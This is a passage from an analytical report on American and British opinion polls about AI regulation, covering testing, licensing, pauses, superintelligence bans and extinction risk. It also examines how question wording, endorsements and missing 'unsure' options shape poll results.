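| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show that they can control it | None | 82% | 8% |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | None | 86% | 6% |

The two proposals with no stated drawback were the most popular. They were also the only two in the table that AIPI worded as statements to agree or disagree with, so their popularity may partly reflect people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. People may also simply prefer an off switch to a government review, and this poll cannot separate these explanations.

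Support for testing differs by 12 points between the first and third rows, although both are about testing powerful models before release. One possible reason is that the government would do the testing in the first case and companies in the third. Another is the order of the questions: AIPI asked about government tests before any other policy, but by the time it asked about the bill, respondents had read many descriptions of danger, including a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems. The 59% in the first row is still a clear majority, and is therefore probably the better guide to what people think of testing before a poll has influenced them.

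Likely voters also preferred mandatory review to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. AIPI stated a cost in the previous question but not in this one.

In Gallup's survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, since these figures add up to 157%. Vigers and Lall do not mention any drawbacks of testing in connection with this question, and expert tests that delay a release by a week might well be more popular than tests that delay it by a year.

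### Licensing, agencies and liability

Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission to build or sell a product. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed one for AI in 2023. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) describes their plan for a federal agency that could audit and license companies developing AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

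The Maryland proposal that 79% favoured comes close to licensing, because the government would not approve a program for general use if it failed the tests. But the approval would apply to the program rather than the company, and the proposal would cover many simple systems unrelated to frontier models. AIPI asked about the most advanced models and compared the review process to the one for new drugs. 68% preferred a formal review before release, while 20% preferred to let companies test their own models and have the government step in mainly after problems occur. The question included a warning that too much regulation could create red tape and slow innovation.

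Support for a federal agency seems to have grown since July 2023, when 56% of voters backed one. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" could account for a good part of the increase.

None of these pollsters asked directly whether developers should be liable when an AI system causes harm. AIPI came closest with an option under which users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and developers would face no additional regulation. 8% chose it, while 78% preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models. However, respondents could have rejected the first option because it ruled out regulation, without having any view on liability.

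One objection to testing in the Maryland survey was that existing law would already hold the developer or user of a harmful program liable. 62% of respondents found this convincing, but 79% favoured tests, so at least 41% must have done both. They presumably think that compensation after harm occurs is not enough.

### Guardrails or a ban

AIPI asked the same voters to compare three approaches, two at a time. "Guardrails" would require companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models, to prevent extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The "ban" was in effect a pause, since it would prohibit building anything more powerful than existing systems only until research had proved it safe. The third approach was no regulation.

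| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the ban is 63% when the alternative is no regulation, but 21% when the alternative is guardrails. Many Americans who endorse a pause or a ban in other polls may therefore want some kind of action, and would be satisfied with safety rules.

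The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ban. AIPI described guardrails as measures that address extreme risks, without mentioning that they might fail. Someone who doubts that companies know how to build such measures has a reason to prefer the ban. But AIPI has no obvious interest in making a ban look unpopular, and the description alone is unlikely to explain the 45-point lead for guardrails.

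### What the government should put first

AP-NORC's September 2026 poll asked what the government should aim for, but not about particular rules. About eight in ten respondents said protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control were both extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times. Majorities also gave high importance to minimising environmental harm and growing the economy. Both goals came ahead of innovation and competition with China.

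Respondents could call all six goals very important, so their ratings don't show which goal they would favor when protecting workers conflicts with growing the economy. The order is still informative, because respondents didn't have to choose between human control and competing with China, yet far fewer rated competing with China highly.

Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar importance to human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with other countries, and Democrats more about the environment. A law on human control would therefore probably divide voters less than one that also limited pollution from data centres.

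### Which rules, and for which models?

Support for "regulation" doesn't show which rule people want, which models it should cover, which level of government should write it or what should happen to a company that breaks it. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate "the use of AI" right after asking whether businesses are open about using it, so respondents could easily have been thinking of a bank's customer service. In the same poll, 38% wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, and another 45% wanted it to require disclosure. Politicians could satisfy many of these respondents without regulating frontier models.

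The Maryland researchers described six particular proposals, and support for them ranged only from 74% to 80%. The proposals included labels on deepfakes (80%), audits of AI programs already in use (78%), disclosure of how companies trained their programs (74%) and an international ban on weapons that choose to fire without a human decision (74%). Because these proposals have little in common, the similar figures suggest that many respondents wanted government action in general, or tended to say yes to whatever was asked, rather than judging each rule separately.

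Enforcement gets the least attention. The Maryland survey specified that a program that failed its tests could not go into general use and that a company would have to fix any problems an audit found. AIPI's questionnaire doesn't specify what would happen if a model failed a compulsory review. Respondents who supported "review" may have imagined a government that could delay or block a release, or one with far less power that could only publish a report.

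### Who should regulate

In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, and 15% wanted the states to. A third were not sure, a high share for a question with two simple options, which suggests that many hadn't thought about it before. AIPI's likely voters were more open to state regulation, and half would let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law.

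People are less sure that government should regulate AI alone. In Fox News' May 2026 poll, 54% of voters assigned a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation to the technology industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. Fox News' December 2025 poll had found voters divided over whether Congress or the industry should oversee AI. Gallup found almost equal support for rules written by the government (54%) and rules that companies agree among themselves (53%), but only 16% wanted each company to write its own.

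AIPI found much stronger support for government standards: 62% preferred standards set and checked by the government, and 24% preferred standards set by companies. Its question mentioned risks to the public and national security and made people choose between the two. The safest conclusion is that most Americans want the government involved and would also let the industry contribute, but wouldn't want each company to set its own standards.

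Neither party has persuaded the public that it can handle AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. The difference between the parties is well within the margin of error. President Trump is unpopular on this issue, with 31% approving of how he deals with AI and 67% disapproving, but the Democrats have gained little from that.

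The Annenberg Public Policy Center argues that AI regulation is less polarised than other subjects. In its spring survey, 24% said Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done about as well as Trump on AI regulation, the highest share for any of eight policy areas. This is a modest sign of agreement, because 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have done a better job. That 65-point gap is smaller than the gaps on immigration and the economy.

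Navigator found that Americans most trust independent experts from outside both the government and the AI industry to regulate AI, perhaps because they distrust politicians. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that majorities of every age group doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, though people can doubt this and still want more regulation.

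### Local officials

Support for regulating AI grew among local US officials between 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and went from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties therefore fell from 32 points to 16.

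The 18-point rise is well outside the margin of error on the change, which is about 6 points for samples of this size. People's tendency to agree with statements put to them may have inflated support in both years, but it would explain little of the rise, because the researchers used the same statement each time. Public awareness of AI also grew a great deal over the same period, so it is hard to isolate the effect of ChatGPT.

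Republican officials in 2023 and Republican voters in 2026 were asked different questions, so their results, 68% and about 60%, do not show that the officials were more favourable to regulation. The officials only had to agree that the government should regulate AI, whereas the voters had to say that it should do *more*. A Republican who was content with existing rules could agree with the first statement and reject the second.

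Among the officials, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% retraining for workers, and 72% regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Only 52% supported audits of hiring software for bias, compared with the 78% of the public who favoured audits in the Maryland survey. But the officials could give a neutral answer, while the Maryland respondents had to favour or oppose. Many officials wanted regulation even though 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs and 30% felt adequately informed.

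### The law in late 2026

American law requires less of AI companies than most respondents want. According to Data & Society's *Our statement on the White House's new approach to AI oversight* (2026), the Trump administration withdrew Biden-era oversight rules in January 2025 and announced in May 2026 that CAISI would test frontier models before release. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, and only 22% of AIPI's respondents preferred a voluntary approach to reviewing models. Illinois has its own audit law, but few Americans want the states to take the lead.

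The November 2026 midterm elections could change this. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*, a Business Times opinion column that favours stronger oversight. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration that would evaluate frontier models before release. His proposal resembles the drug-style review that 68% of likely voters preferred in AIPI's June poll.

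## British polls on regulation, pauses and superintelligence

Britain has no law on frontier models, although the Labour Party promised one before it won the 2024 general election. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that the new government repeatedly delayed its AI bill while it tried to revive a struggling economy. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation. Two months later, UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government's hands off approach, survey finds* (2025) described the policy as "wait and see". The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

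The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' models before release. But as Perrigo notes, it has no authority to make a company change a model or to rule that a model is too dangerous to release.

Nuala Polo works on public policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. According to TechRound, she sees a "major misalignment" between the AI regulation the public wants and what the government offers. Polls support her view on regulation in general. The evidence that Britons want a pause or a ban is weaker, and much of it comes from a campaign group.

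### The research institutes' surveys

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have run two large surveys together. Their report *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) covers the first, of more than 4,000 adults in Great Britain in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) carried out the second on its own probability panel in November 2024, according to its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The second survey had 3,513 respondents from across the UK. Both samples were random, according to *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation by Modhvadia, one of the researchers. Most other British polls on AI rely on people who signed up to take surveys.

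Between the two surveys, the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The rise is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the change is about 2 points for simple random samples of this size, and about 3 if unequal weights halve the information in each. Only the later survey included Northern Ireland, which has about 3% of the UK's population, so its inclusion can explain at most a point of the rise.

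UKTN described the rise as a growing desire for regulation, but the institutes measured whether laws would make people more comfortable with AI. Someone already at ease with AI could say yes without wanting regulation, and someone who wants very strict laws could say no because no law would make him comfortable. The share who want regulation could therefore be higher or lower than 72%.

It is also unclear which AI systems people wanted laws for. The institutes asked mostly about particular uses of AI, 17 in 2022 and eight in 2024. The eight were facial recognition in policing, decisions on welfare eligibility, loan decisions, cancer detection, mental health chatbots, robotic care assistants, driverless cars, and large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Only the last is closely connected to frontier models. People who had just been thinking about facial recognition and welfare decisions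 may well have had those in mind when they answered about laws.

The government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs its own surveys of attitudes to data and AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* notes that both the department's surveys and those of the two institutes found that people view AI more favourably when its use is well defined and has tangible benefits. Someone can therefore want strict laws on AI and still welcome a program that looks for cancer in scans.

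In polling that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in December 2025, 89% supported an independent AI regulator. Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the institute's announcement, adds that momentum behind British legislation appeared to have stalled. Like the American totals for "regulation", the 89% figure doesn't show which powers people had in mind.

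### Left and right

Support for AI regulation is about equally high on the British left and right. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) analysed the November 2024 survey by political outlook in *BSA 42*, a chapter of NatCen's British Social Attitudes series. They used panel members' earlier answers to a standard set of questions that place people on one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. On each scale, they compared the third of respondents closest to one end with the third closest to the other.

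Around seven in ten people said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, and NatCen reported that people across political orientations widely shared this view. NatCen had expected people on the right to be less keen on regulation, since the right generally favours free markets. Digital skills and income may affect attitudes to regulation more than politics does. This analysis uses the same survey that produced the 72% figure, so it does not confirm that figure independently.

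Sippy and colleagues found political differences over particular uses of AI. They scored each use from −3 to +3 by subtracting each person's level of concern from the benefit that person saw. For AI that decides who is eligible for welfare, the average was −0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right. For facial recognition in policing, it was 0.8 on the left and 1.5 on the right. The averages for large language models were almost the same, at 0.3 on the left and 0.4 on the right. A law on frontier models might therefore cause less argument between left and right than a law on how the police or the benefits office use AI.

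British voters differ clearly by party on whether to tax AI. In May 2026, 47% of Britons supported a tax on AI and 20% opposed it, according to YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, and 38% among Conservatives. Supporters of Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, were split, with 34% for and 31% against. Voters who agree that AI needs regulation may well disagree about who should pay for it.

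### Regulation that slows development

About two thirds of the public said AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slows development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. The figure comes from King's College London's *AI and the future of work*, for which Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over between 16 and 22 April 2026. It is more informative than the 89% support for an independent regulator because respondents had to consider a drawback. But the drawback was vague, and people who don't care how fast AI develops give up nothing by agreeing.

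Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* reports that Elena Simperl, who directs King's College London's AI institute, concluded from the survey that Britons are asking for a better approach to AI rather than a slowdown. She is right that accepting a slowdown in exchange for regulation is different from wanting one. But her remark is hard to defend as a description of British opinion, because when other pollsters asked Britons directly about slowing or pausing AI, about half or more were in favour.

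Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* also covers choices between safety and economic opportunity. Respondents preferred more active regulation across six policies. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, with extra interviews among Black and South-East Asian adults and in marginal constituencies. The report gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 1,300 people.

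Diffusion's conclusion that the public "has already made up its mind on AI" is too strong for these results, since people can lean towards safety in a survey without having settled views. The same study, *UK AI Compass*, found that 80% did not trust the government to manage AI, so most of the people who want more regulation must doubt the government that would have to introduce it.

### ControlAI's polls

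ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for laws against superintelligence, has commissioned YouGov to ask Britons about much more specific rules than the research institutes did. YouGov ran the first of these polls on 18 and 19 October 2023, about two weeks before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The table gives the main results from ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), with a dash where ControlAI gives only the share in favour. A training run is the computing job that produces a model.

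| Proposal, October 2023 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% | 8% |
| Companies must register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | – |
| Regulation of how companies create models, as opposed to how they deploy them | 71% | 9% |
| Limits on AI models that we don't currently understand | 69% | 11% |
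| Public policy should prevent superintelligent AI outright | 60% | – |
| An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | – |
| Slowing the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

ControlAI's summary paraphrases the questions. It describes people as agreeing, disagreeing or not knowing when asked about registering and creating models, and as supporting or opposing the watchdog and the slowdown. Every item in the table proposes more control over AI, so people who tend to agree with whatever they are asked would have raised all the figures.

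ControlAI treats the low share of "don't know" answers on technical matters (18% on registering training runs and 20% on regulating the creation of models) as a sign of real support. Very few people can have had an opinion about registering training runs before YouGov asked them, so most of the 74% were probably expressing a general wish for someone to oversee AI companies. That wish is relevant to policy, but it isn't support for a register in particular.

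Respondents did, however, distinguish between proposals rather than agree to everything. Three times as many opposed a slowdown as opposed a global watchdog. A slowdown was also slightly less popular than preventing superintelligence, although preventing it forever sounds more drastic. One likely reason is that a slowdown could delay products people expect to use, while few were waiting for superintelligence. The gap between 74% and 60% means that at least 14% of respondents wanted policy to stop AI from becoming superhuman *rapidly* but did not agree that it should rule out superhuman AI altogether.

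Support varied little by party, with more than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanting policy to prevent a rapid rise to superhuman abilities. Although "Leave" voters had rejected a powerful international institution in the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, 81% of them supported a global watchdog for AI, compared with 85% of "Remain" voters. Leave voters were more likely than Remain voters to support a treaty against smarter-than-human AI, by 69% to 60%. For both proposals, support in each group was at least as high as the national figure, so people who hadn't voted in the referendum must have been less supportive.

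In a larger poll for ControlAI, YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI gave *Time* exclusive access to the results, along with a statement by 16 lawmakers from both major parties asking for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The table combines figures from Perrigo's article and ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025).

| Proposal, January 2025 | In favour |
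|---|---|
| A law requiring developers to prove that AI systems are safe before release | 87% |
| Compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| A ban on AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| A legal basis for AISI, with the power to act as a regulator | 74% |
| A licensing system | 71% |
| A ban on AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
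| A ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% |

ControlAI reports only the share in favour of each proposal, so these figures do not separate opponents from people who were unsure. It says respondents also preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current unregulated approach, but that description would lead almost anyone to prefer the framework.

A tendency to agree matters much less for the top of the table than for the bottom. If the way YouGov asked had inflated every figure by 15 points, 72% would still want developers to prove their systems safe, but only 45% would want a ban on smarter-than-human AI. An effect that large is unlikely, and a majority may well support a ban, but a figure of 60% in a campaign group's poll does not prove it.

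The two results also show that at least 27% of respondents wanted proof of safety without endorsing a ban. In practice the two policies could have the same effect, because if nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is safe, a law that demands proof would keep companies from releasing one. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, told *Time* that developers should not pursue such systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". Respondents may have imagined a test that most companies could pass, as most manufacturers pass car crash tests.

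Support for a ban was 60% in both polls, but YouGov asked about public policy and a treaty in 2023 and about prohibition by law in 2025. The matching results are therefore weak evidence that opinion stayed the same in the 15 months between the polls.

Labour had pledged to make AISI a regulator, and 74% of respondents wanted this. That is probably the most awkward result for the government, because the institute already exists and tests models. Only 9% of respondents trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest on regulation.

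### A pause, September 2026

Opinium polled UK adults about AI in September 2026, when people in the industry were warning about their own products. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. In the poll, 69% wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. In the same poll, 37% said companies should pause development of the most powerful AI systems until stronger safeguards are in place, and 18% said development should stop altogether.

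If respondents could choose only one of these answers, 55% wanted at least a pause. Twice as many chose the pause as a complete stop, so most of this group objected to the lack of safeguards. At least 14% of adults wanted more regulation but neither a pause nor a stop. LBC's article omits the sample size and the exact question, which makes this poll harder to assess than the others from that month.

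Public First also polled six countries for Politico that month, making people choose between pausing and continuing. Dnews reports a similar figure for the UK, where 51% favoured a pause. IRTAFAX gives the margin of error as 2.2 points, so the poll can't show whether most of the British public supported a pause. Together, the two polls make it likely that about half of British adults favoured a pause that month and that they clearly outnumbered those who wanted to carry on.

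These figures are lower than the 60% who favoured a ban on smarter-than-human AI in January 2025, but this doesn't mean people became less cautious. Public First asked about pausing further development, which would affect much more than a ban on superintelligence.

In the same poll, 53% of Britons said they would accept their country falling behind in AI development for the sake of safety. That could be easier to accept in Britain than in a country that leads in AI.

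Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, called the results a classic "techno-panic", in which people widely fear future harms although few real ones have occurred so far. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. He thinks people have heard frightening stories but have not yet experienced the benefits, and that their opinions will improve when they do.

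British opinion has so far moved in the opposite direction to Chilson's prediction, which may yet come true. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 46% of Britons thought in 2023 that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. By 2026, after many more people had tried them, the figure had fallen to 38%. Excitement about these products fell by 8 points between 2025 and 2026, to 29%. Chilson could reply that most people are still waiting for the real benefits, since only 35% of Britons felt that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives.

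His argument about timing is stronger. Both polls took place during an unusual run of alarming news, and neither firm had asked its question about a pause in Britain before. Support may have been temporarily high.

### Britain and the United States on the same question

Public First offered respondents in both countries the same choice on the same days, so its poll is the best basis for comparing them. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% of the 2,064 American respondents favoured a pause, 31% favoured continuing and 22% didn't know. In Britain, 51% favoured a pause, about three points more than in America.

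The margin of error on the difference between the two countries is about 3.1 points, so the gap is about as large as chance alone could produce. The UK also had the highest figure of the six countries, and the highest of several results is likely to be partly due to chance. Britons and Americans were probably about equally favourable to a pause.

The countries differed more in how closely opinion followed party. In the United States, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Dnews reports that caution about AI largely crossed party lines in Europe and Canada. Part of the reason may be that no leading British politician had dismissed the warnings as Trump did when he called them a hoax.

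### Human extinction

Nearly two thirds of British respondents told Public First that there is at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Digi24. Among Americans, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Across the six countries polled, between 22% and 33% considered the risk very low or nonexistent.

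Polls that ask about the same danger in other ways get very different results. In an online YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, but only 29% were *very* concerned. A threat to humanity could also mean something less than extinction, such as mass unemployment or war.

Few British adults name AI as a likely cause of human extinction without being prompted. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) covers a survey of about 1,500 adults in Great Britain, recruited through the online panel Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024. Rethink Priorities asked them, without giving them a list, to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about the same as natural disasters (10%) but far fewer than climate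 change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) or pandemics (37%).

The 9% and the "nearly two thirds" are compatible, because a person can consider AI a moderate risk and still name three others first. The Rethink Priorities survey also took place two years earlier, before AI agents had broken into companies and the industry's leaders had called for a slowdown, so its figure would probably be higher now. But some of the gap must come from people who rarely think about the risk until a pollster asks about it.

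The words pollsters use for the risk also make a difference. On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Someone who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably call that realistic, and could also call it a low risk on Public First's scale. Neither answer shows what probability, if any, people have in mind.

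When the government hosted its AI safety summit in 2023, 50% of Britons said they first associated AI with everyday life, such as jobs and society, and 18% with humanity's survival, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. These figures had barely changed since YouGov last asked, despite the publicity around the summit.

In June 2026 people still mostly expected everyday harms from AI. ONS, the national statistics office, found that 81% of adults thought AI could make it hard to tell whether news is fake, 77% expected it to use personal data without consent, and 63% thought it could increase their chances of experiencing cybercrime. A bill limited to superintelligent systems, like the one the 16 lawmakers asked for, would not address most of these problems.

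## How question wording changes the answers

Two pollsters can ask almost the same question and get very different answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices. 55% were in favour and 41% were opposed. In April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a very similar question and estimated that 70% of the public supported the idea and 21% opposed it. The wording can hardly explain the 15-point gap in support. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which, if anything, should have increased support for regulation. More likely causes are differences between the samples and the three months between the surveys, when ChatGPT was becoming widely known.

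A gap between two polls only suggests that wording matters. A split-sample experiment can show that it does, but pollsters have run few of these on AI policy. For most features of a question, the evidence on AI still comes from comparing different polls or different questions in the same poll.

### Leaving out "unsure"

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many split-sample experiments in the 1970s and collected them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they explicitly offered a "no opinion" option, roughly a fifth of respondents typically moved to it, while the balance of opinion among the rest usually stayed about the same. Without that option, many people give an opinion on something they know nothing about. In an experiment by George Bishop and colleagues, about a third of respondents took a side on the fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975".

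The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 gives an idea of how much this could matter for AI. According to The Straits Times, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and the other 32% were unsure or didn't answer. Leaving out the 32% gives

for a slowdown: 55 / (55 + 13) = 81%

against: 13 / (55 + 13) = 19%

That is very close to the split of about 80% to 20% that Balara reported for Fox News and the 77% to 23% that Axios reported for Harris. But the match doesn't prove that a missing "unsure" option produced those larger majorities, because Fox News and Harris also asked about different trade-offs.

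The calculation also assumes that unsure people would split in the same way as everyone else. If Ipsos had made them choose and they had split evenly, the result would have been 71% to 29% in favor of a slowdown. If they had all opposed a slowdown, it would have been 55% to 45%. Only 4% of the same respondents took no side between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the world, so at least 28% took a side on that question but not on a slowdown.

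AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) is a clearer example, because the same people answered questions with and without an unsure option. AIPI asked 1,000 Californians about Senate Bill 1047, a proposed state law on the largest AI models, and 38% weren't sure whether their representatives should vote for it. Three questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. The published answers include no unsure option, and 60% chose "just right". Someone with no opinion would probably find that the easiest answer, so the 60% is poor evidence that Californians had considered how strict the bill was.

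### Agree or disagree

Schuman and Presser found that about 60% of one random group agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are. About 57% of another random group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Some people must have been ready to agree with either statement.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found something similar with AI. They showed American voters unattributed statements by five well-known people. Each statement got more agreement than disagreement, although the speakers contradict each other. 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is against the working man and undermines America. 38% agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI could help make the future vastly better, and 18% disagreed. Voters were almost evenly split on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that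 AI is quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. The ranking is still informative, since 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, nearly twice as many as agreed with Andreessen.

Agreement is even harder to interpret when the statement contains an accusation. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a Blue Rose Research (2026) survey in which 64% agreed with a statement describing an economy "already rigged for the elite". ITIF is a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, so it has an interest in the matter, but its objection is sound. A person could agree because prices are high and have no particular opinion on AI. Blue Rose Research also found that 79% were concerned about "the government not having a plan" to protect workers from job losses caused by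 AI, a wording that assumes there is no plan.

General support for regulation is too strong for acquiescence to explain. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in December 2025 how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.54 in the United Kingdom and 5.40 in the United States. Nobody rated the opposite statement, so acquiescence probably raised these averages a little. The AIMS survey, which used the same scale, had a rough correction for acquiescence of 0.15 points. Even a correction several times larger would leave both averages well above the midpoint of 4.

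### Endorsers and critics of a pause

When a question names who supports a proposal, respondents can judge the proposal by its supporters. In 1995 the Washington Post asked about repealing the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. It told half of its respondents that President Clinton wanted the repeal and the other half that Republicans in Congress did. People tended to follow their own party.

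In its first question about a pause, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter asking for one, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" (YouGov 2023). Critics complained about this poll, so YouGov tested the wording a few days later by randomly giving each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions. Rethink Priorities then tried a fourth wording on its own sample.

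| Poll, April 2023 | What the pollster told respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause because of "profound risks" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, first version | Nothing about supporters or critics | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, second version | The same as on 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April, third version | The same, plus critics who think the letter overstates the risks and threatens "enormous" benefits | 60% | 20% |
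| Rethink Priorities | Some technology leaders want a pause and others disagree | 51% | 25% |

Mentioning the technology leaders and their fears raised support by 4 points, and adding their critics lowered it by 1. Both differences could easily be chance. Each version went to about 333 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 7.5 points, before accounting for weighting. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but an experiment this size could miss an effect of 5 points, so it is safer to conclude that wording probably didn't have a large effect.

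Schuman and Presser found that adding a real counterargument to a question often changes people's answers, unlike just adding "or do you oppose it?" The critics cited in YouGov's question may have had little effect because the question first mentioned a thousand signatories and a warning about humanity.

Support differed more between YouGov's two polls than between the three versions of its question. The same wording got 69% support on 3 April and 61% about a week later, a larger drop than chance alone would normally produce. The later respondents had already answered questions about human extinction, which might have been expected to increase support for a pause. Support may have fallen because news of the letter had begun to fade. A researcher who compared the 69% with the 57% from the bare question would have attributed 12 points to wording, but the wording experiment found a difference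 of 4.

Rethink Priorities wrote "some" technology leaders instead of "more than 1,000" and included the opposing argument. It also recorded 20% as neutral and 4% as not knowing. It suggests that its more neutral framing could explain why it found lower support than YouGov. The neutral answers may explain some of the difference but not all of it, since 67% of people who took a side in Rethink Priorities' survey supported a pause, compared with 75% for YouGov's most similar version. The remaining gap could come from the wording or from the sample, which Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific and adjusted with a statistical model to match the adult population. Everyone in its survey saw the same version of the question, so the results can't separate the two effects.

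### Safety against innovation

Pollsters can raise or lower support for a policy by mentioning its benefits or drawbacks. In a March 2025 survey, 62% of voters wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair "even if it slows innovation", and 20% preferred fewer rules even if this increased the risks (Change Research, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*). Both options included a drawback, but the first also described the rules attractively, as making AI "safe and fair".

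Lundgren and Tallberg ran a much larger experiment on the same choice, with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,029 in the United Kingdom. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people compare pairs of proposals whose features vary at random so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. For each of three fields (the workplace, policing and warfare), people read about the benefits and risks of AI and then compared three pairs of proposals.

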